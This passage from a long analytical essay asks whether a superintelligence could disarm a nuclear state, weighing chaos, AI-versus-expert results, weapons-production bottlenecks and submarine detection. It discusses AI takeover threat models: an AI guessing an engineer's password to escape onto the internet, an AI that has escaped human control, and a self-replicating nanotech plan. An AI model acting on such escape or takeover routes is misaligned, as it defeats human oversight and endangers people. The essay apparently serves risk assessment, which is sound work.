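If the measurement becomes a thousand times more precise, d shrinks to d/1,000 and the horizon grows by ln(1,000)/L, or about 6.9/L, regardless of how precise the original measurement was. Doubling the horizon is far harder because it requires squaring the ratio of D to d.

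*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* applies this reasoning to a ball bouncing between three round bumpers, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres from the next. Every bounce multiplies the error by about five. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown to more than 2 centimetres, so the ball might miss the next bumper. By the same arithmetic, if the launcher is accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the ball's path can be predicted for about three bounces. Making the launcher a million times more accurate, to the width of an atom, would extend the prediction by fewer than nine bounces.

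Weather forecasts are useful for several days, but Heninger and Johnson note that after about ten days the simulations do worse than the historical average for the date. If errors doubled every day and a half, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend forecasts by 15 days. The actual gain may be smaller, because small eddies change faster than large ones. Errors at small scales therefore also grow faster, and each refinement may add less time than the one before. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, writes that fluids seem to have a fixed prediction horizon that reducing the initial error cannot extend. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe conventional simulations in which tiny disturbances reach even the largest planetary patterns after about two weeks.

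This growth of errors also affects machine learning. *How chaotic is chaos?* points out that a model trained to an error of one part in a hundred million is still an approximation, so its forecast of a chaotic path will eventually go wrong.

Some features of chaotic systems are predictable. Nobody can forecast the exact weather in Moscow on a given day next January, but it will probably be cold. A superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. But Heninger and Johnson warn that in some systems the statistics also shift chaotically, which makes even the averages unreliable.

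People may be partly chaotic too. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) cites evidence that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, with errors growing substantially in less than a second. If this affects decisions, even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon diverge from the original, so an AI could not find words certain to work on the person by testing them on the copy. This is more speculative than the weather example, because nobody knows how much of the chaos in neurons affects behaviour, and people predict one another well enough without simulating neurons. AI Impacts also concedes that intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems, and doubts that people aided by narrow AI could keep up with a superintelligence.

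### When the data do not contain the answer

Suppose an engineer who chats with an AI for a week has also set the password that keeps it off the internet. The password is ten lower-case letters or digits, so there are nearly four million billion possibilities. The AI has the chat log and one guess. It can do much better than chance, because people tend to choose real words and the AI can tell from the log which languages the engineer speaks. Lists of leaked passwords would also help.

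Now suppose the AI also learns that the password is the name of the engineer's first cat. This narrows the search a great deal, but strangers who never appear in the log named the cat before the family got it. The AI can rank common cat names, but after that, thinking further would barely help. It could easily get the answer by, say, asking about childhood pets, but then it would be collecting new data.

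The same problem affects physical objects. A perfect theory of silicon could give the band gap of a pure crystal, but not that of a particular lump whose temperature and impurities nobody has measured. A missile's blueprints don't show whether the missile in a particular silo has a corroded connector.

### Do these limits matter in practice?

An approximate answer is often good enough. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and no known algorithm solves every large case exactly in a practical time. But a fast algorithm can guarantee a route at most 50 per cent longer than the best one, and a delivery company can use such a route. Materials scientists use rough simulations to reject most candidates, then test the rest in a laboratory. An approximate key doesn't help to break encryption, because a key with even one wrong digit is useless.

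A long comment on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argues that playing well doesn't require predicting the ball's path far ahead. Good players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp where its path is predictable, so they don't need to calculate 12 bounces ahead. Another commenter notes that professionals can keep one ball in play for days. Similarly, the plasma in fusion reactors is chaotic, but fast control systems keep it contained by correcting each deviation while it is still small. Fast reactions can therefore make up for poor forecasts. A player who badly needed a high score could also get one by opening the back of the machine and tampering with it.

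This reply refutes the claim that unpredictability always puts a low limit on what intelligence can achieve. But AI Impacts explains that a controller must be able to push on a chaotic system in the same way as the disturbances do, and faster than the errors grow. Reactor engineers can surround their plasma with magnets and sensors. An attacker can steer its own drones just as closely, but it normally has no such access to an enemy submarine or the officers aboard.

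Measurement can also replace prediction. A coin toss is random to the person who calls it, but a robot with a high-speed camera may be able to work out the result while the coin is in the air. Similarly, an attacker that could watch a missile truck continuously would not have to guess where it was going.

*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, a short online essay, accepts that no mind can break the laws of physics but argues that people underestimate how much those laws permit, since some human feats already look impossible. Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken, has identified Jordan from its pavement and Indonesia from a picture of blue sky. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a sheet nineteen feet long after a 20-minute helicopter flight. The essay's other examples are Magnus Carlsen playing ten blindfold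 chess games at once, an FBI negotiator talking two armed bank robbers into surrender by telephone, and the drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán running his business from prison.

Commenters objected to most of these examples. Rainbolt's famous video shows only his best guesses, and he credits years of practice. Guzmán had suitcases of cash for bribes and a brother outside to run the cartel. Surrender may well have been in the surrounded robbers' own interest. The feats still show that outsiders are poor judges of how much someone can learn from a photograph or achieve with a telephone call, and sceptics should take that seriously. But Rainbolt succeeds because pavements differ from country to country, and no amount of practice would let him tell two countries apart if their pavements were identical.

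### What this means for a disarming strike

These limits apply to some parts of a disarming strike. An attacker cannot know a month ahead whether skies will be clear over every missile base on a chosen day, though it could wait and use a three-day forecast. It also cannot be sure how an officer will react to an ambiguous warning on a given night, however well it estimates the odds. Studying a crew's past movements will not reveal its next hiding place if the crew picks it by rolling dice. Defenders can easily add such randomness, and they can also plant false data, which is the basis of Geist's argument about deception. A simulation cannot guarantee that a complex new weapon will work the first time against equipment its designers have never examined, so the designers will need experiments.

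Much of the attacker's task requires no long-range prediction. Finding a submarine means detecting where it is now, which depends on what signals reach the sensors. Silos don't move, so the attacker doesn't need to predict their positions. A warhead coasting through space follows a smooth path that radar can project minutes ahead, although decoys may follow the same path. Hackers need to find one usable flaw, which doesn't require forecasting the behavior of the whole network. The room for improvement in each task depends on the signals, machines and software involved, and can't be determined from general theorems about chaos or computation.

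## How far ahead of top human experts is AI where the gap has been measured?

Contests between people and AI give some evidence of how close the best people are to the limit of possible performance at a particular task. By autumn 2026, researchers had run enough of these contests to test a prediction two prominent sceptics had made in advance.

### A prediction of little headroom

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They were most confident that it would not outperform teams of people using simple automated tools.

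Narayanan and Kapoor gave "irreducible error" as the main reason. Election results depend partly on chance, which limits how accurately anyone can forecast them, and they thought trained people were already close to that limit. They regard chess as a misleading guide because it rewards very fast calculation, which few real tasks require. When a task does require such speed, as controlling a nuclear reactor does, people build narrow machines for the fast parts and stay in charge of the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI should be compared with people who have AI too, rather than with unaided people, because humans have always relied on tools.

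The essay excludes military AI, so it contains no forecast about nuclear weapons. If its reasoning held up, it would still support the view that a superintelligence would be only a limited improvement on top human experts, because a disarming strike involves guessing what an enemy will do, and the defender would have AI too.

### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

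The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. The table shows how much each group shifted opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
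|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The 4.1 comes from a separate analysis, in which the AI led the uncoached debaters by 6.0. In the first two experiments, no individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

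The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached group, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. So the AI apparently won by supplying more material, and there is little sign that it understood people better than a champion debater does.

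In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These results don't strictly refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because people lose nothing by changing an opinion about policy, and a small gift to charity is hardly against anyone's interest. They had already made that objection to an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus. But the results are evidence against their broader view. Skilled people fell well short of what was possible in these conversations because they were too slow, and Narayanan and Kapoor had expected speed to matter in only a few tasks.

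When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Experienced negotiators or politicians might have done better than the debaters in the study. The participants were also paid volunteers reading messages from strangers, whereas a missile officer is trained to distrust unexpected messages from strangers. Nobody has measured whether an AI could talk such an officer into disobeying an order.

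### Forecasting

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants in the forecasting website's seasonal contest had estimated things like the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat the entries of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

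The newspaper gives the places but not the points, so the size of the lead is unclear. Luck also plays a large part in a contest with about fifty questions. In the spring Cup, humans took the first two places and an AI took third. While the summer Cup was under way, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15 per cent chance of winning it.

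Other comparisons suggest that AI and top human forecasters are about level. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and the leading bots on 99 questions about events in early 2026. The professionals won, but by much less than before. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no clear difference between AI and superforecasters, the people who have done best in years of forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores in that comparison date from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* adds that nobody has yet held a proper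 contest between AI and the company's own forecasters.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. That seems premature for forecasting, because they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people, and a narrow win in one tournament is compatible with that. Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have responded directly to the 2026 results. *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a talk Narayanan gave in July, defends their general framework as correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself.

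AI has a far bigger lead in speed and cost than in accuracy. A forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one AI company provides one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, describes a bot that read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government documents to answer one question. It estimates that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. A general staff with such a system could ask thousands of questions a day that it would once have had to guess at.

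Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of sports results and film takings, suspects that forecasts can't become much more accurate, because prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 per cent in that study. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues deliberately try to make matches even, and that forecasters have already removed about three times as much uncertainty from geopolitical questions as the markets did from sport.

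Alexander then makes his own estimate, on a rough scale where an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and perfect foresight 100. He assumes that the best possible AI would improve on top humans by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before it. If the improvement were as large as the one from simple statistics to prediction markets, the best possible AI would score 56. It would score 65 if the improvement matched the one from ordinary superforecasters to the best team, and 85 if it matched AI's lead over humans in chess. If a market gave a 50 per cent chance to an event that was going to happen, an AI with each of these scores would, on average, put the chance at 54, 56 and 62 per cent respectively.

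Alexander describes parts of this as napkin math, and a few easy assumptions could change the numbers a lot. The numbers still give an idea of what superhuman forecasting might look like. Investors would pay a fortune for an edge of 12 percentage points, but a president deciding whether to risk a war would not learn enough from it about whether a rival would retaliate.

That president's question is also harder because it is conditional, about what would happen if he attacked. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in Forecasting Research Institute tests, and that experts think these systems still trail the top superforecasters.

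### Mathematics and open-ended research

In mathematics, the apparent gap depends heavily on the test. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems with known answers, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. The best AI score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), although Epoch AI corrected and shortened the set in between. The test can no longer measure how good a system is once it gets nearly every problem right.

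*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore uses 68 of the 652 problems that were still open on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, an AI had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a computer language that lets software check every step of a proof. Five AIs each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 per cent.

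That score is far below 97.6 per cent, but none of the mathematicians who had tried the problems had solved any of them, so an expert given the same money and the 72 hours of working time that the rules allow would probably have solved none either. The score shows how far AI is from solving every problem on the list, but it is a poor measure of how AI compares with human experts. Epoch AI (2026) has since listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Evidently, somebody with more time, more attempts or a better idea could solve many of them.

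Announcements by AI companies are harder to interpret because they usually leave out the failures. In August 2026 OpenAI presented Astra's solutions to ten open problems, with Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that Lean removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician must still confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. None of the ten had been peer reviewed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success and had not disclosed how many, so the success rate is unknown.

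Where no program can check the answer, AI still does worse than experts. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using a different company's model, ended much the same way.

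Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. Still, the contrast with mathematics makes sense. An AI working in Lean can try thousands of approaches and learn immediately which ones fail, but an AI designing an experiment gets no such feedback when it decides what is worth testing and whether the result would convince a sceptic. Developing a new weapon involves both kinds of work.

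### Chess with pieces missing

Chess has the longest record of superhuman AI. Unlike the other fields, it also lets players measure how much material extra skill is worth, by removing some of the stronger side's pieces until the game is even.

In chess without a handicap, people have almost no chance against the strongest engines. The highest rating any human has achieved is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while the strongest engines are rated around 3600. Under the standard formula, a player rated d points below an opponent should expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point, which gives Carlsen less than 0.02. The true figure is uncertain because engines get their ratings mostly by playing one another.

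The lead looks smaller when measured in pieces. According to Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, a one-pawn handicap would have put humans back in front in 1997, when a computer first beat the world champion. He estimates that it would now take about 2.4 pawns. A knight is usually counted as three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine. In 2016 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, by 2½ to 1½ despite giving him small handicaps, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. Playing without a knight, it lost 5–1 to the grandmaster David Smerdon in 2020.

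Versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, that volunteers trained specially for these games have since beaten grandmasters despite starting without a knight, at least in fast games. A missing rook or queen is a much bigger handicap, and a grandmaster with plenty of time to think should beat an engine that starts without one. According to an AI model that Alexander consulted, perfect play could overcome a handicap of at most three to five pawns and could not win without the queen, though he admits that he knows nothing about chess and could not follow the model's reasoning.

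Each side starts with pieces worth 39 pawns, not counting the king. A lead in skill that makes victory almost certain in an even game can therefore make up for a shortage of only about 6 per cent in material. A brilliant general might overcome a larger shortage of troops, because an extra piece is unusually decisive in chess, where good players can nearly always turn it into a win. But a lead in skill can win every even game and still be worth only a fairly modest advantage in resources, so it is a mistake to infer unlimited power from an unbroken run of victories.

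The handicap games are most relevant to an AI that has escaped human control and starts with few resources. A government with a superintelligence might also have a larger army than its opponent's, in which case the games would understate the government's strength.

War differs from chess in other ways, and they do not all favour the same side. Armies hide their forces, whereas chess players can see the whole board. A cleverer attacker could use this to deceive its opponent, but it may not know where its own targets are. Engines learned chess from millions of practice games under fixed rules. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so an AI would have to practise in simulations that might be wrong about something important. Unlike a chess player, who cannot add pieces during a game, a state that fears for its deterrent can build decoys, send more submarines to sea or shorten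 the time it needs to launch, and it can retaliate if it is losing.

### Why the lead is so uneven

How AI compares with top human experts varies by task, so no single multiple of human ability describes it. AI is furthest ahead where it can practise easily and find out at once whether it has succeeded, as in chess and formal proof. It has a clear lead in written persuasion because it can produce more material than a person in the same time. It roughly matches the best human forecasters, and chance may prevent it from doing much better. It remains behind in open-ended research.

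These results also set a minimum for superintelligence, which would by definition outperform the systems tested in 2026 in most of these fields. Chess engines kept improving for decades after they overtook the world champion, though Alexander notes that they gained the third pawn of advantage a little more slowly than the first two. He expects forecasting to provide a similar test within about two years. If AI matches the best human forecasters and then stops improving, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that chance limits how accurate forecasts can be, but it could also mean only that one way of building forecasters had run out of improvements.

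Some of the work in a disarming strike resembles the fields where AI has done best. AI can learn to detect faint patterns in sonar recordings by training on old ones in which the answer is known, if the attacker has enough recordings of the enemy's submarines. Judging whether a frightened government will fire is much closer to forecasting, and there are no past nuclear exchanges to learn from.

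## How quickly and cheaply could its designs become working weapons?

Suppose a superintelligence designs an underwater drone that can follow an enemy submarine for months. Before the drone is usable, engineers have to build a prototype, test it at sea, find out why it leaks or loses its target, and try again. A factory then needs batteries, sensors and perhaps new machine tools to make hundreds of drones. Crews have to practise with them, and the drones have to exchange data with satellites and command posts that other firms built years earlier. Launching any new satellite would also mean waiting for a rocket. An AI that thought ten thousand times faster than people would greatly shorten some of this work but barely affect the rest.

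### Where extra intelligence stops helping

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) names five things that limit what more intelligence can achieve, much as a lack of planes limits what an air force gains by hiring more pilots. First, the outside world moves at its own speed, so cells take days to grow and hardware takes time to make. Second, data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Third, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Fourth, laws, habits and governments slow things down. Fifth, no amount of intelligence can break the laws of physics.

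Even so, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five or ten. One of his reasons is that cleverer scientists might have thought of CRISPR gene editing much sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

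He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but he is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one, although the average pace would be no faster. One year allows fewer rounds of experiments. A laboratory with enough robots can run a thousand experiments at once, but an experiment that depends on the result of the last one has to wait for it. If the submarine-hunting drone needs five successive three-month rounds of sea trials, the trials take 15 months, however many drones take part.

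Amodei assumes an AI that obeys the law and avoids hurting people. A government in a hurry could skip some of the safety reviews, and an AI that had escaped human control might ignore them all. He also thinks an intelligent AI would gradually find ways around most obstacles, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal trials. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, includes the reply that nobody can be confident the remaining obstacles are unavoidable. That's fair, but an attacker would have to find a way around them before its rivals caught up.

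Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, expect most of the delay to come after a new AI method is invented, as companies turn it into products and people then change how they work to use them. Electricity barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn from unlimited crashes.

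The essay also shows how a successful test can mislead. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its maker tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A submarine detector could fail the same way if it had learned a quirk of the test range.

Electricity is a better guide to whole economies than to a single weapons programme, which has one customer with a large budget and the power to give orders. The US Navy began developing the Polaris missile in 1956 and, after several failed test flights, sent the first submarine armed with it on patrol in November 1960. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, separate their argument about slow diffusion, which concerns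 jobs, from their argument about the misuse of AI. Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, because an attacker also learns slowly when mistakes are dangerous. It can hardly practise on the enemy's real submarines without risking discovery.

### The bottleneck formula

A short formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, shows how much the slow parts of a project matter. Suppose AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − p, and the accelerated part now takes p/s. The project as a whole therefore speeds up by

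speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work accelerated (p) | That share becomes 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

A ten-year weapons programme might spend six years on research, design and paperwork and four on building and testing. An AI that did the first part ten times faster would finish the programme in 4.6 years. An AI that did it instantly would still need four years, saving only about seven months more. This favours the bounded view, because even an enormous advantage in thinking can bring weapons into service only modestly sooner.

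But the formula treats the slow part as fixed, and a superintelligence might shorten it. It could plan so well that it needed fewer tests, as MIRI argues, or choose a design that existing factories could make. If it cut the four years of building and testing to one, the programme would run ten times as fast as before. A government could also start building the factory before the tests were over, at the risk of having to rebuild it. The dispute over speed depends mostly on how far an AI could shorten the slow part of a real weapons programme, which nobody has measured.

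### Could weapons become ten times cheaper?

The formula also applies to money, if s is the factor by which AI reduces part of the spending. Pimpale claimed in June 2026 that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold, without any progress in robotics. This could reverse the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to neutralise each unit the other side spends on weapons.

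Pimpale supports the claim with the financial accounts of two American space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales make up 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is production. If AI made everything except production free, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of 2.0 to 3.2. To cut costs tenfold, they would also have to make production three to five times cheaper.

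Pimpale expects the rest of the saving to come from production. Part of production spending pays manufacturing, quality and test engineers, who do much of their work at a desk. The price of parts bought from other firms also covers those firms' desk work. For example, a star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and for tests that prove the device is fit for space, and the makers sell too few to spread these costs thinly. Military products also need extra documents and security procedures, which AI could handle. The work requires people with security clearances, who are scarce and therefore expensive, but a government could clear an AI once and then copy it.

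All of this could save money, but Pimpale does not show that it would cut costs tenfold. Proving that a star tracker will survive a launch, for example, still involves shaking a real one. He acknowledges that some research spending goes on propellant, test facilities and hardware. If those took even a tenth of the research budget at the company that spends most on research, they would make up nearly 5 per cent of its total spending, almost half of the 10 per cent that a tenfold cut would leave.

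The two companies may also be poor models for an arsenal, because they build rockets in small numbers. A $100 million development cost adds $1 million to the price of each missile in an order of 100, but only $1,000 in an order of 100,000. An attacker that needed tens of thousands of interceptors would therefore spend most of its money on production, where an AI without robots helps least. Mass production would lower the price of each missile, but a rival with weaker AI could do the same.

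The AI in Pimpale's scenario can do most office work and programming, but it is not necessarily superintelligent. He says that even an infinitely capable system would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. A far cleverer AI would add little to the savings in his scenario by doing the same desk work better, so to save much more, it would have to invent weapons that were cheaper to build.

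### Evidence from a laboratory and from software

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI advice makes up for a lack of practical skill. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete biology tasks, such as growing cells and assembling DNA. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the safety filters that normally block some answers about biology.

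Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI users succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. They did no better at assembling DNA, partly because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have had no effect or even reduced the chance of success.

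So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. AI users got further through nearly every stage, and more time might have let some of them finish. The models are now more than a year old, and a weapons laboratory would employ experienced technicians rather than beginners. The trial is still useful because the models did very well on written biology tests, but those scores would have poorly predicted what beginners could do with the models' help.

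Software should be an easier case, since a programmer can release a new version without a factory or a test range. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (recorded sets of changes) and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but put out only 1.3 times as many releases.

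By the bottleneck formula, this is roughly what would happen if AI had made a quarter of the work 17 times faster and left the rest alone. The comparison is loose, because a longer program is not necessarily a better one. Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the work people still have to do to review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (At zero, a project would need the two in fixed proportions.) The number of new apps rose in most of the four large app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps did not rise. Either many of the apps were poor or people had not yet discovered them.

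The paper has not been peer reviewed. It does not directly measure software quality, and it has no data on programs that companies use internally. Hobbyists on GitHub also don't face the deadlines of a government preparing for war. The bottleneck is also easing. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10 per cent, and the full set of tools raised them by 30 per cent. If AI learns to do the reviewing as well, the old figures will no longer be a guide, though weapons would still need physical tests and factories.

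### Factories that build more factories

The most ambitious answer to these bottlenecks is to automate physical work as well. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how this could happen in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the number of robot factories could double about once a year. In the last stage, tiny machines build almost anything that physics allows. The trial by Hong and colleagues is the closest to a test of the first stage. It found only a small benefit, but it used much weaker AI than Forethought has in mind.

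Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, supports the yearly doubling with figures from the American economy. Government tables show what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and companion tables list the machines and buildings each one holds. Binder replaces all the workers with robots and computers, then calculates how fast the whole system could grow if all its output went into further growth. A new factory today needs people to staff it, but in a fully automated economy the factories would also make their own workforce. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced human labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

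*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical version of the argument, gives a central growth rate of 0.79 a year, which implies a doubling time (ln 2 divided by the rate) of between ten and eleven months. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If people consumed half the output, it would be 20 months. If the economy ran on solar or nuclear power, it would be closer to two years than one.

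These calculations assume that AI can do every kind of human work at a competitive cost, but they leave out new inventions, so a superintelligence might do better. Binder estimates that a country two years ahead in such an economy would have four times its rival's production. Growth would be much slower in the early years because the economy would start with few suitable robots. Total output would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four. At that rate, a two-year lead would give a country only about 40 per cent more electricity than a rival that started with the same amount.

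Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. Specialised equipment can take more than a year to arrive. In his longer essay on counterforce, Pimpale estimates that a country with a big enough lead in AI could prepare a disarming strike in two to five years. Two years would leave time for perhaps one round of factory-building and little time to correct mistakes.

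Critics doubt that growth would be so smooth. A commenter on the technical version argued that makers of advanced computer chips might be unable to double production every year, because their industry is so complex and orders equipment so far in advance. The reply was that chips are a small part of the total and companies could order more equipment to make up for the delays, but that broad industry categories might hide such a problem. A missile programme could similarly run short of rocket motors while the wider economy boomed. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* (2023) adds that new bottlenecks may appear soon after AI replaces human labour.

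Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers. This is the bottleneck formula with p at 95 per cent and s unlimited. The argument applies to a shortage of workers, if the freed workers can learn the remaining task, but extra workers cannot shorten a three-month sea trial.

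Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to show how likely it is, according to a note on the reposted version of his podcast interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026). This may be the fairest criticism of his work. If an industrial explosion did happen, a country that started early could eventually outproduce its rivals in almost every weapon. But satellites could photograph the thousands of factories and power plants it would be building, so its rivals would have some warning.

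### Machines too small to see

Some people expect a superintelligence to bypass ordinary factories with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky once sketched a plan in which an AI designs proteins that form a microscopic factory, which builds a better factory that makes tiny machines. These machines copy themselves and spread around the world. If the plan worked, the AI would need hardly any workers or equipment at the start, and production would grow rapidly without the years of construction in Binder's model.

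Sceptics reply that nobody knows whether such factories are possible, let alone practical. The AI would have to predict how its proteins would behave together in a working machine, which is much harder than predicting the shape of one protein. It would have to do this, and get the next stages right, with few or no experiments. If the plan had five independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, it would succeed about one time in three.

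Supporters point out that sceptics once doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that AlphaFold, an AI far short of superintelligence, has since done so for a great many proteins. Microscopic machinery can also copy itself, as living cells do. And an AI with a laboratory could repeat failed steps, which would considerably improve its odds. These replies make the idea harder to dismiss, but cells evolved over billions of years to survive and reproduce, and nobody has shown that engineers could make them, or anything like them, build a weapon to order. Forethought places nanotechnology after the robot factories, so in its account the factories would still have to come first. Machines that worked would still have to reach the enemy's missiles, including those aboard submarines that the attacker had not found.

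## Could it find every missile submarine?

A ballistic missile submarine is about 170 metres long and 13 metres across. Satellites can photograph it in port or on the surface, but seawater absorbs radar almost at once and blocks most light within a couple of hundred metres. Once the submarine dives, searchers depend mainly on sound. Sound travels a long way under water, but its speed changes with temperature and depth, which usually bends its path and can leave some places near a noisy object in silence. Searchers also have to distinguish any sound that reaches their microphones from the noise of waves, rain, shrimps and merchant ships.

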